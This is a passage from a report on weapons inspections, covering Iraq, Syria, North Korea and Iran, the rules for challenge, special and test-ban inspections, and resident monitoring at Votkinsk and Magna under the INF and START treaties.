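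The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country without government obstruction. Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, presented its main findings to the US Senate in October 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and concluded that the biological programme had ended in 1995–96. It also concluded that Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

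The inspectors' negative findings of 2003 were therefore largely correct, and the governments that dismissed them were wrong. But Iraq still had some chemical weapons. In 2014 The New York Times reported that American and Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011. All dated from before 1991, and many had corroded, although some still injured the soldiers who handled them. Most were leftovers that Iraq's own weapons programme had lost track of, but inspectors who had promised to find every munition would have failed.

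### Why a largely disarmed Iraq still looked guilty

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, along with documents about them, which left no means of proving that the weapons were gone. Inspectors could estimate how many Iraq had made, then subtract those it had used and those that UNSCOM had seen destroyed, but they could not tell whether the rest had been destroyed or hidden.

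Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq claimed to have used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, while an Iraqi air force document recorded about 13,000. The 6,500-bomb difference represented about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. An UNSCOM inspector had found the document in 1998, but Iraqi officials had taken it from her. Nobody has found a hidden stock near that size, and a faulty wartime record would explain the difference as well as hidden bombs would.

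Iraq's earlier lies made innocent explanations hard to believe. Hussein Kamel's defection did most to expose Iraq's deception, but he also told UNSCOM, before he returned to Iraq and was killed in 1996, that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. His account was essentially accurate, but the inspectors could not verify it, and the interview became public only in 2003.

Hussein also had reasons for secrecy unrelated to hidden weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Britain had a similar reason for resisting inspection of its air force between the world wars. Hussein's guards also wanted to keep foreigners away from his palaces, so a refusal to let inspectors into one was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than outsiders supposed.

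Iraq also had little to gain from cooperating. The Security Council had promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq disarmed. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq complained that inspectors would always want more and that inspections served to prolong the sanctions. In the inspection game, this means Iraq could expect to face much of the penalty for cheating even if it complied.

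Inspectors could still believe South Africa even though it had destroyed its nuclear weapons in secret. It built six and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, with no inspectors present. It also destroyed much of the design paperwork and did not publicly admit that the weapons had existed until March 1993. But it had kept its enrichment plant's operating records, which the IAEA could use to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the plant should have produced. The uranium account did not balance at first, and South Africa gave inspectors access to its records and staff while they worked through the difference. The agency eventually found the declared stock consistent with the plant's history. UNMOVIC notes that inspections there went ahead without incident, as they did in Libya, because the government had admitted its past programme and invited the inspectors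 in. South Africa was credible because it had kept the plant records and had no history of lying to these inspectors about what they found.

### What inspection achieved and what pressure achieved

Military threats did the most to get inspectors into Iraq. Sanctions remained in force from 1998 to 2002, yet Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until an invasion looked likely. UNMOVIC describes military, political and economic pressure as crucial, and says Iraq exploited divisions within the Security Council. But the air strikes of December 1998 ended the UN's access for almost four years.

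Informants and defectors supplied addresses and documents that inspectors might never have found alone, but they could also be wrong. Visits were useful for testing their tips as well as following them up. An Iraqi known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003. UNMOVIC visited the place where he said he had worked on them and found no sign of the laboratories.

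The effect of inspection is easiest to see in Iraq's missile programme. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq tried to conceal some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, halted them when the permanent monitoring system began operating, and resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. This timing fits well with the idea that inspections deterred Iraq, but UNMOVIC was an inspection body judging the record of inspections. Iraq also had more money in the later period, because the UN had let it sell oil to buy food and medicine since late 1996.

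Deterrence by inspectors cannot explain everything that Iraq refrained from doing. On the Iraq Survey Group's findings, Iraq did not resume making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons even in the four years when no inspectors were there. UNSCOM had destroyed the main plants, which would have taken time and money to replace, and Hussein wanted the sanctions to end, which gave him a reason not to be caught. Inspections and sanctions probably reinforced each other here. Sanctions limited what Iraq could buy, while UNSCOM's monitoring of imports helped to show what it was buying. (A later section takes up the general evidence on sanctions.)

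### Syria's declaration and what it left out

In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty. The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

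The OPCW never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete. If the declaration had been complete, this would have been one of the most successful disarmament operations on record. From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists compared the declaration with samples, interviews and documents, and found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients that Syria had not declared. By May 2026 Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues the team had listed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

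Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors to see more. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now believes more than 100 others may have been part of the programme. Its teams began visiting in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts, and the authorities had handed over 37 boxes of documents. Samples from decaying barrels in the ground contained chemical warfare agents.

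The inspectors' largest find came in May 2026, at undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central areas. It consisted of dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those they used in Eastern Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). The mission also said that Syrian teams located the weapons and OPCW inspectors then verified them. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the findings a "momentous discovery".

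Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the find confirmed his staff's reports since 2014 that the old government had withheld information and tried to mislead them (quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). That is fair, but knowing that the declaration was incomplete had not enabled anyone to seize the weapons. During the about 12 years that the OPCW had been reporting the gap, Syria kept the munitions and repeatedly used chemical weapons.

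The search was slow even with the new authorities' cooperation. Inspectors needed 14 months of visits to reach the munitions, partly because the OPCW pulled its staff out for several weeks in the spring of 2026 as regional security worsened. Syria's envoy told the Security Council that mines, Israeli strikes and the old government's secrecy had also slowed the work (Arab News' *Secrecy, mines and Israeli strikes complicate removal of Assad-era chemical weapons*). The new authorities also did not control every site. In early 2026 the Syrian army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the OPCW.

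It is too early to say how much remains. By May the OPCW thought at least four of the sites it had visited could be ones Syria should have declared. That proportion should not be applied to the 100 or more suspected locations, because inspectors visited the sites they considered most important and could reach safely. Later news comes mainly from Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in showing progress. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported in September that Syria was working with inspectors to destroy the undeclared weapons. In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

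The change of government has also helped nuclear inspectors. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said Syria's transparency had allowed the agency to settle its questions about nuclear work under Assad (Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026)).

The official accounts that inspectors examined in Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2024 both had large gaps. Iraq's gaps were mostly due to lost records, but Syria still had usable weapons. Inspectors could not have distinguished the two cases by the size of the gaps. A better indicator was that chemical attacks continued in Syria after it had supposedly disarmed, whereas nobody had credibly accused Iraq of using chemical weapons since 1991. Gaps in an account give inspectors good reason to demand more access, but they need other evidence before concluding that the missing items exist.

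### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, and used them to date the work. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium in separated plutonium shows roughly when it was separated. The samples indicated at least three rounds of separation, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly from the same operation.

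The inspectors' findings proved that North Korea's plutonium declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The missing plutonium could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea might have hidden waste from earlier reprocessing. Samples from those sites could have narrowed the estimate, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

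Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors then lived at Yongbyon for eight years, monitoring sealed buildings and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. North Korea separated no plutonium from those rods while they were there. But the deal postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made, and it gave inspectors no general right to search elsewhere. During those years, North Korea was secretly buying uranium enrichment equipment, some of it from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

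The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, reprocessed its spent fuel rods and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A new agreement brought inspectors back to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had built the hall inside a building that inspectors had known as part of a fuel fabrication plant.

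Resident inspectors were effective at guarding a known stock of material, and their expulsion was an immediate warning to the world that the stock was no longer safe. But they could do little about efforts to build a bomb by a different method at sites they had no right to enter.

The IAEA now relies on satellite images and open sources. Using these, it reported in November 2026 that North Korea had begun extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The agency has also seen signs that the old plutonium reactor is still running and that a second, light-water reactor has been operating since April (Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026)). None of this shows how much enriched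 uranium North Korea has, and Grossi's April estimate of its arsenal was loose. Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026) gives it as "a few dozen warheads."

### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers gave inspectors the most detailed view they had ever had of an enrichment programme. They could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily, and instruments measured the enrichment level continuously. They also monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and inspectors recorded each step.

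Inspectors had more difficulty getting access to undeclared sites in Iran than to declared ones. In 2019 they found uranium particles in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, which Israel had publicly identified. The following year Iran refused for about seven months to let them sample two other locations, where they also found uranium once they were allowed in. In June 2025 the IAEA's governing board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate over such sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

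Well before the bombing, inspectors had lost much of the access they had under the nuclear deal. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors, so the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, and they still had good knowledge of the uranium. When the Israeli attacks began on 13 June 2025, they had directly verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The full amount would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's measure is that a state could make one bomb from roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

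The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran later let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). An agreement signed in Cairo in September set procedures for inspecting the rest of the facilities. On 20 November the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

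By early 2026 the IAEA was tracking some of Iran's uranium by satellite. It saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored material enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked for access. Iran replied that the complex had been illegally attacked. American and Israeli strikes resumed on 28 February. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but President Trump declared it over three weeks later. This account comes from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

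In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News reported. Iran admitted inspectors only to Bushehr, where they carried out routine work in June, September and October. The agency has said it cannot confirm that all declared material is accounted for. Its inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

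Iran says that inspections cannot return to normal while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. The fear is reasonable, since an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an attacker. The IAEA lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected by the strikes of June 2025, including the Tehran Research Reactor and a research laboratory. According to Tabnak, the agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at both in 2026 and did not get in. Iran's fear explains these refusals less well, because the locations of both sites are already publicly known.

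### Declared and undeclared sites compared

In all four of these states, inspectors did different work at declared and undeclared sites, and depended on outsiders to different degrees.

| State | Declared sites | Undeclared sites | Source of the lead to undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Chemical weapons; a germ-weapon plant with a false cover story | Calutrons; documents on nuclear and biological weapons | Informants, foreign intelligence, a defector |
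| Syria | The declared chemicals and 27 production facilities | Dozens of bombs and rockets | The government that replaced Assad's |
| North Korea | Plutonium that contradicted the declaration | Two suspected waste stores, never sampled | American satellites |
| Iran | Enrichment rising to 60% | Uranium particles at several places | Mainly foreign intelligence |

At declared sites, inspectors could measure quantities, supervise destruction and notice when a machine or sample did not match the official account. They were good at showing that a declaration was false, but they seldom discovered undeclared sites themselves and usually learned of them from someone else. This was true of Iran's two main enrichment plants. An opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and Iran disclosed Fordow in 2009, apparently after learning that Western intelligence had found it.

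Inspectors' work at declared sites still made those tips more useful. The plutonium samples from Yongbyon gave the IAEA grounds to ask about the waste stores, and Iraq found it harder to deny a biological programme because it could not explain its growth medium. Inspectors who knew a country's declared programme well could also recognise a bad tip, as UNMOVIC did in 2003.

The record of undeclared sites is bound to make inspectors look more successful than they were, because it includes only the sites that someone eventually found. Iraq is the only one of the four countries where a later search was thorough enough to show that little remained. A similar search is under way in Syria but has not begun in North Korea or Iran.

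Inspectors may know little about a site even after it has been declared. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the war of June 2025, and the strikes forced the agency to cancel its first visit. The plant is one of the 22 declared facilities, but according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

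## Who can demand a visit to an undeclared site, and how are the host's secrets protected?

A tip about an undeclared site helps inspectors only if somebody has the right to send them there. The Security Council imposed that right on Iraq after a war, but most states have agreed only to weaker versions of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the IAEA's agreements with states and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty all provide for such visits. They differ most in who must request a visit and how easily other governments can block it.

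### Challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any place on another member's territory or under its control. The treaty had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the inspection but cannot request one. In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general reminded members that his staff cannot start an investigation of any kind.

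The accusing state sends its request to the director-general and the 41-member Executive Council. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead when at least nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

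The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable after that. The accusing state draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. Within 24 hours of the landing, the host must accept this line or propose another that encloses all of it. By hour 36, it must bring the team to the perimeter, where the two sides can negotiate the line for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's line is used, but by hour 108 the host must give the team access inside the accusing state's line. The inspection can then last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

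While they wait, inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They cannot search people or private cars, so someone could drive documents out. Masahiko Asada's chapter on challenge inspection, in the same book as Mathews's, calculates that a host has up to about 120 hours to prepare. Asada cited experts who thought this acceptable because traces of chemical agents survive in production equipment even after extensive cleaning. That reasoning works well for a factory, but less well for a store of sealed shells, which a host could try to move before the inspectors reach the gate.

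The host has no right to refuse, although inspectors cannot force their way in. Their report must record how much access they received, and the Council then considers whether the state has broken the treaty. Grave cases can go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The treaty also lets a host take account of constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, officials need a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. As Asada reads the treaty, a government that could not get one in time would not be in breach.

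### Special inspection and complementary access

Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA can seek a special inspection without an accusation from any member state. It can do so when the information it has from a state, including the results of routine visits, is not enough for it to do its job. It must consult the state first, and it needs the state's agreement to visit additional locations. The agreement sets no fixed notice period, time limit or perimeter. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, but the agency's Board of Governors can also decide that access is urgent and demand it immediately. A state that still refuses risks a finding of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council, as happened to North Korea in 1993.

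In states that have accepted it, the Additional Protocol gives the agency a quicker right, called complementary access. The agency picks the place without a Board vote and gives the 24 or two hours' notice described earlier. It can ask to see any building at a declared nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there, so such a request doesn't imply any particular suspicion.

The agency's right to visit an undeclared location elsewhere is narrower. Inspectors can go there to take environmental samples, but if the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at neighbouring places or by other means. The agency must also normally give the state a chance to explain any inconsistency before asking to visit. In 2020, Iran refused complementary access for sampling at two locations for seven months, then gave way after the Board passed a resolution. Political pressure therefore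 still mattered, even though the agency had not needed anyone's permission to ask.

### The test-ban inspection

The test-ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. As Ifft explains, even clear evidence that a state is preparing a test is not a valid reason to request an inspection. A member can base its request on data from the treaty's network of monitoring stations, lawfully gathered technical intelligence, or both.

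A 51-member Executive Council must then approve the inspection within 96 hours, with at least 30 votes in favour. The accused state hears of the request within hours, and the team should arrive within six days of it, so the state has several days' warning. Inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs such as aftershocks and radioactive gas. They have up to 60 days, which the Council can extend by 70. The host must accept the inspection, but it can restrict access to areas of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. A member that refuses an inspection can lose its treaty rights, and the case can go to the UN.

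The voting rules could easily decide whether a visit takes place. Suppose that 20 Council members favour an inspection, 15 oppose it and the rest stay away. A chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes, but a test-ban inspection would not, because approving it takes 30.

| Right | Who asks | Who can stop it | Warning before entry | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
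| Challenge inspection | A member state | 31 of 41 Council members, by voting against | Up to about 120 hours | None by July 2025 |
| Special inspection | The IAEA | The host, unless the Board demands access | Not fixed | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Complementary access | The IAEA | No other government | Usually 24 hours, sometimes 2 | Regular |
| Test-ban inspection | A member state | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting in favour | Several days | None, as the treaty is not in force |

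### One visit under managed access

No real challenge inspection exists to show how a host would protect its secrets, but *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 specialists from eight countries worked through a fictional one. In the scenario, 30 inspectors visit a chemical complex with about 50 structures, where the United States suspects that nerve agents are being made. The host uses its full 108 hours, then sends all the workers home. It says this will give the inspectors more freedom, but it leaves them almost nobody to interview, and keys to several buildings are hard to find.

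The research laboratory has 15 rooms, and the host says confidential government work is going on inside. The host lets the inspectors enter five rooms, chosen at random by number. All five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it, but the host replies that only the selected rooms are open.

Random selection protects secrets by letting the host keep most rooms closed, and a cheat cannot know in advance which ones the inspectors will choose. But it works better when a violation is spread across many rooms. If three of the 15 rooms held evidence, five random choices would find at least one of them about 74% of the time, compared with 33% if only one room did. According to Tucker's summary of the discussion, the method works best in places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Some participants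 thought it was probably the wrong method for the laboratory, even though the team had agreed to it. Several would have preferred the inspectors to walk past all 15 open doors first, then choose five rooms to examine closely.

If the laboratory had contained a secret but lawful machine, the host could have covered it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host would then have had to make every reasonable effort to show that the machine was unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover. John Walker of the British Foreign Office, who presented the lessons of practice inspections at his government's sites, told the workshop that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

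The next day the inspectors ask to sample some drums that appear to hold chemical waste. The host refuses and offers water leaving the waste-treatment plant instead. It also insists on "blinding" software, which hides part of the inspectors' own analyser's results from them. At the strictest of its five settings, the software reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from the treaty's list of warfare agents and their closest ingredients. The chemist cannot tell which chemical was found, whether the match was exact, or whether the machine was working. The mobile analyser's software also does not report a new agent missing from the treaty's lists. The workshop's preferred solution was to run the full analysis with the host's representatives watching.

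A host that withholds access must try to offer another way to settle the concern. The water sample is a poor substitute, because the contents of sealed drums may never have gone through the treatment plant, which also handles waste from other factories in the area. A yes-or-no test on a drum would have protected the host's commercial secrets and come much closer to answering the inspectors' question. Testing a known sample first would have shown that the machine worked.

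The imaginary inspection finds no banned chemicals but leaves several questions open. The host's deputy foreign minister calls the inspection frivolous and demands compensation, much as an honest host might.

### How often states have used these rights

According to Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the chemical weapons treaty, some people involved with it in 1992 expected at least three or four challenge requests a year in its early years. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no state had made one since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for missions designed for each case, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In early 2026, inspectors visited a Syrian location that held undeclared items, by arrangement with the new authorities (OPCW, 2026). They had learned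 of the items from the fallen government's chemical weapons experts.

The IAEA has publicly used special inspection in two cases. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and the agency confirmed a small undeclared plutonium experiment. North Korea refused the other. The agency routinely uses complementary access, but mostly at or near declared sites. Test-ban inspectors have only held exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014, because several states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have not done so.

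### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Governments' main fear in requesting an inspection may be that it will find nothing, because a guilty state could then cite the result in its defence. Asada thought that even this inspection system might fail to find evidence of a real violation, since chemical weapons are much harder to verify than nuclear material. Governments may also fear making an accusation they cannot prove. If the Council finds that a state has abused its right to request an inspection, it can consider making that state bear some of the cost. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. The United States, however, was willing to accuse Iran publicly. At a treaty conference in 2003 it said it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent, but it did not ask for an inspection. Iran denied such claims.

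Poor preparation increases this risk. By May 2025, 51 members had still not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The treaty requires both. A team that spends its first day sorting out these details gives the host more time to clean up.

Protecting intelligence sources is another plausible reason. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, and Tucker's workshop expected that anything a government told the Council would probably leak. The accuser does not have to name its sources, but inspectors with only 84 hours on site need precise directions, and those could reveal who or what supplied them. However, governments gave UNSCOM and the IAEA many tips about undeclared sites, so the need to protect sources does not rule out inspections. It may still discourage a government from putting its case before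 41 others.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. They propose automatic triggers for a future AI treaty so that no state has to make the accusation. Russia's protection of Assad's government in the Security Council fits their argument, but they don't list cases in which a patron prevented a request. A patron would also struggle to find the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. Its protection would matter more before a request, if it threatened to retaliate against the accuser, or after an inspection, when other states had to decide on a punishment.

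The most favourable explanation is that the right has deterred violations, leaving nothing to inspect. It did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons for more than a decade as a member. It may have deterred others, but the threat has probably become less credible with time. In the earlier example with a 40% chance of detection and a penalty four times the gain, deterrence required inspections at least half the time. Few governments would expect inspections that often after 28 years without a request.

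Deterrence and the other explanations all predict an absence of requests, but internal government records could distinguish between them. If deterrence is the main reason, the files of states with good intelligence services should contain few serious suspicions about other members. If they contain many, along with memos advising against a request because it would expose a source, offend an ally or end in an inconclusive search, deterrence explains much less.

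Records from the suspected states would be more direct evidence if they showed that officials had cancelled a weapons project, or decided not to start one, because they feared a challenge inspection. The documents that Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW could show whether Assad's officials ever took the possibility of such an inspection seriously. But deterrence failed in Syria, so we can learn little from its files about states where it may have worked.

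If members let the OPCW's staff request inspections based on confidential tips, and well-founded requests soon followed, then the need for a government to make a public accusation had probably been discouraging such requests. The IAEA's regular use of complementary access is only weak evidence for this, because most of those visits do not begin with an accusation.

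## Does a permanent office or resident inspector achieve more than visits?

An inspector who already lives beside a plant doesn't have to wait for someone to demand a visit. UNSCOM's monitoring centre in Baghdad worked this way. Other examples of resident presence are export officers at embassies and the team at the AI company Anthropic from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Resident inspectors mainly add continuity. ElBaradei wrote in UNIDIR's journal that inspectors on site learn what is "normal" at a plant, so they can spot an odd event and ask about it early. They also hear things that nobody would put in a report, and they can reach a locked door in minutes rather than days.

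But resident inspectors may come to sympathise with the people they see every day. The host can learn their routine and often controls their visas, housing and office space. In the inspection game, a resident inspector makes inspection almost certain for anything they can watch, but does not help to detect violations they cannot see or do not recognise.

In the four cases below, a permanent presence seems most useful when a known item has to leave through a known exit. None of the cases directly compares a permanent presence with visits, and the effect of permanence is often hard to separate from the effects of surprise or the power to punish.

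### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988 at Votkinsk, a closed city where a factory had assembled the SS-20, one of the banned missiles. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both teams could patrol the fence and watch the exits day and night but could not enter the plants.

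The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that left by rail in a canister much like that of the banned SS-20. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles also had similar first stages. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long and the SS-20's was 2.87 metres, so the inspectors were looking for a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and the treaty let them use an imaging device to see the missile's dimensions. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile at random and look inside its opened canister.

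Suppose the factory shipped 60 missiles a year and one canister held an SS-20. Eight random openings would find it about 13% of the time, which is less than the 20% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. If five canisters held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 52%. Imaging every railcar removes this sampling problem, and the United States did not regard its monitoring as fully operational until it could do so.

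The work at Magna was simpler. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, and the Soviet inspectors observed every one that left. The Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage, and the inspectors checked its cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. The limits were initially 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, according to FAS.

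At Votkinsk, the American inspectors needed Soviet cooperation to start using their most important equipment, an X-ray machine for railcars called CargoScan. Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings for it, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the machine and the operating procedures (FAS). CargoScan was not in use until March 1990, about 20 months after the first inspectors arrived.

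The delay ended in a confrontation. On 1 March 1990 Soviet officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving the plant. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviet side had not agreed that CargoScan was ready. The two sides parked the railcar inside the American compound while their governments discussed the dispute. On 9 March the Soviet officials took it away unscanned, although they opened the canister at Peterson's request. Two more missile railcars left that day after the Americans inspected them only by hand. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month the inspectors were scanning railcars, according to FAS.

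Residence clearly helped here, because the inspectors knew of the problem at once and could examine the missile by other means. A team visiting a few times a year might have learned of it much later. But the inspectors could not hold the train. They got their scans because two governments that wanted the treaty to survive settled the matter. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a "rare low point" in the treaty's implementation.

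Reciprocity probably helped too. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to check on it. Each government knew that if it treated the other's inspectors badly, its own could expect the same.

The inspectors had few chances to pick up informal knowledge. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in 1991, wrote that its 30 members lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, their hosts often refused, and they always had an escort. Residents in these conditions learn little beyond what they see at the gate.

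Nobody can say whether the Soviet Union would have shipped SS-20s through an unwatched gate, because no comparable plant went unmonitored. The United States also didn't rely on the gate alone, since American teams made 452 other inspections under the treaty, according to FAS, to check the initial declarations, watch missiles being destroyed and confirm that sites had closed. The treaty ended in August 2019 over a different weapon, after the inspection rights had expired. Washington accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729, and Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reported that Moscow refused to let Americans examine it.

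### From a permanent post to 18 visits

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, kept American monitors at the Votkinsk factory to count mobile long-range missiles as they left. It also provided for visits to bases, stores and test sites. When START expired in December 2009, Russia insisted that the treaty's successor have no such monitors. One source of resentment was that the United States had up to 20 people at Votkinsk while Russia had none at an American plant, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*.

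New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced the post with notifications and visits. Each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left a factory, and recorded the serial number of every missile in a shared database. Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten of these were at operational bases, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide everything but their number.

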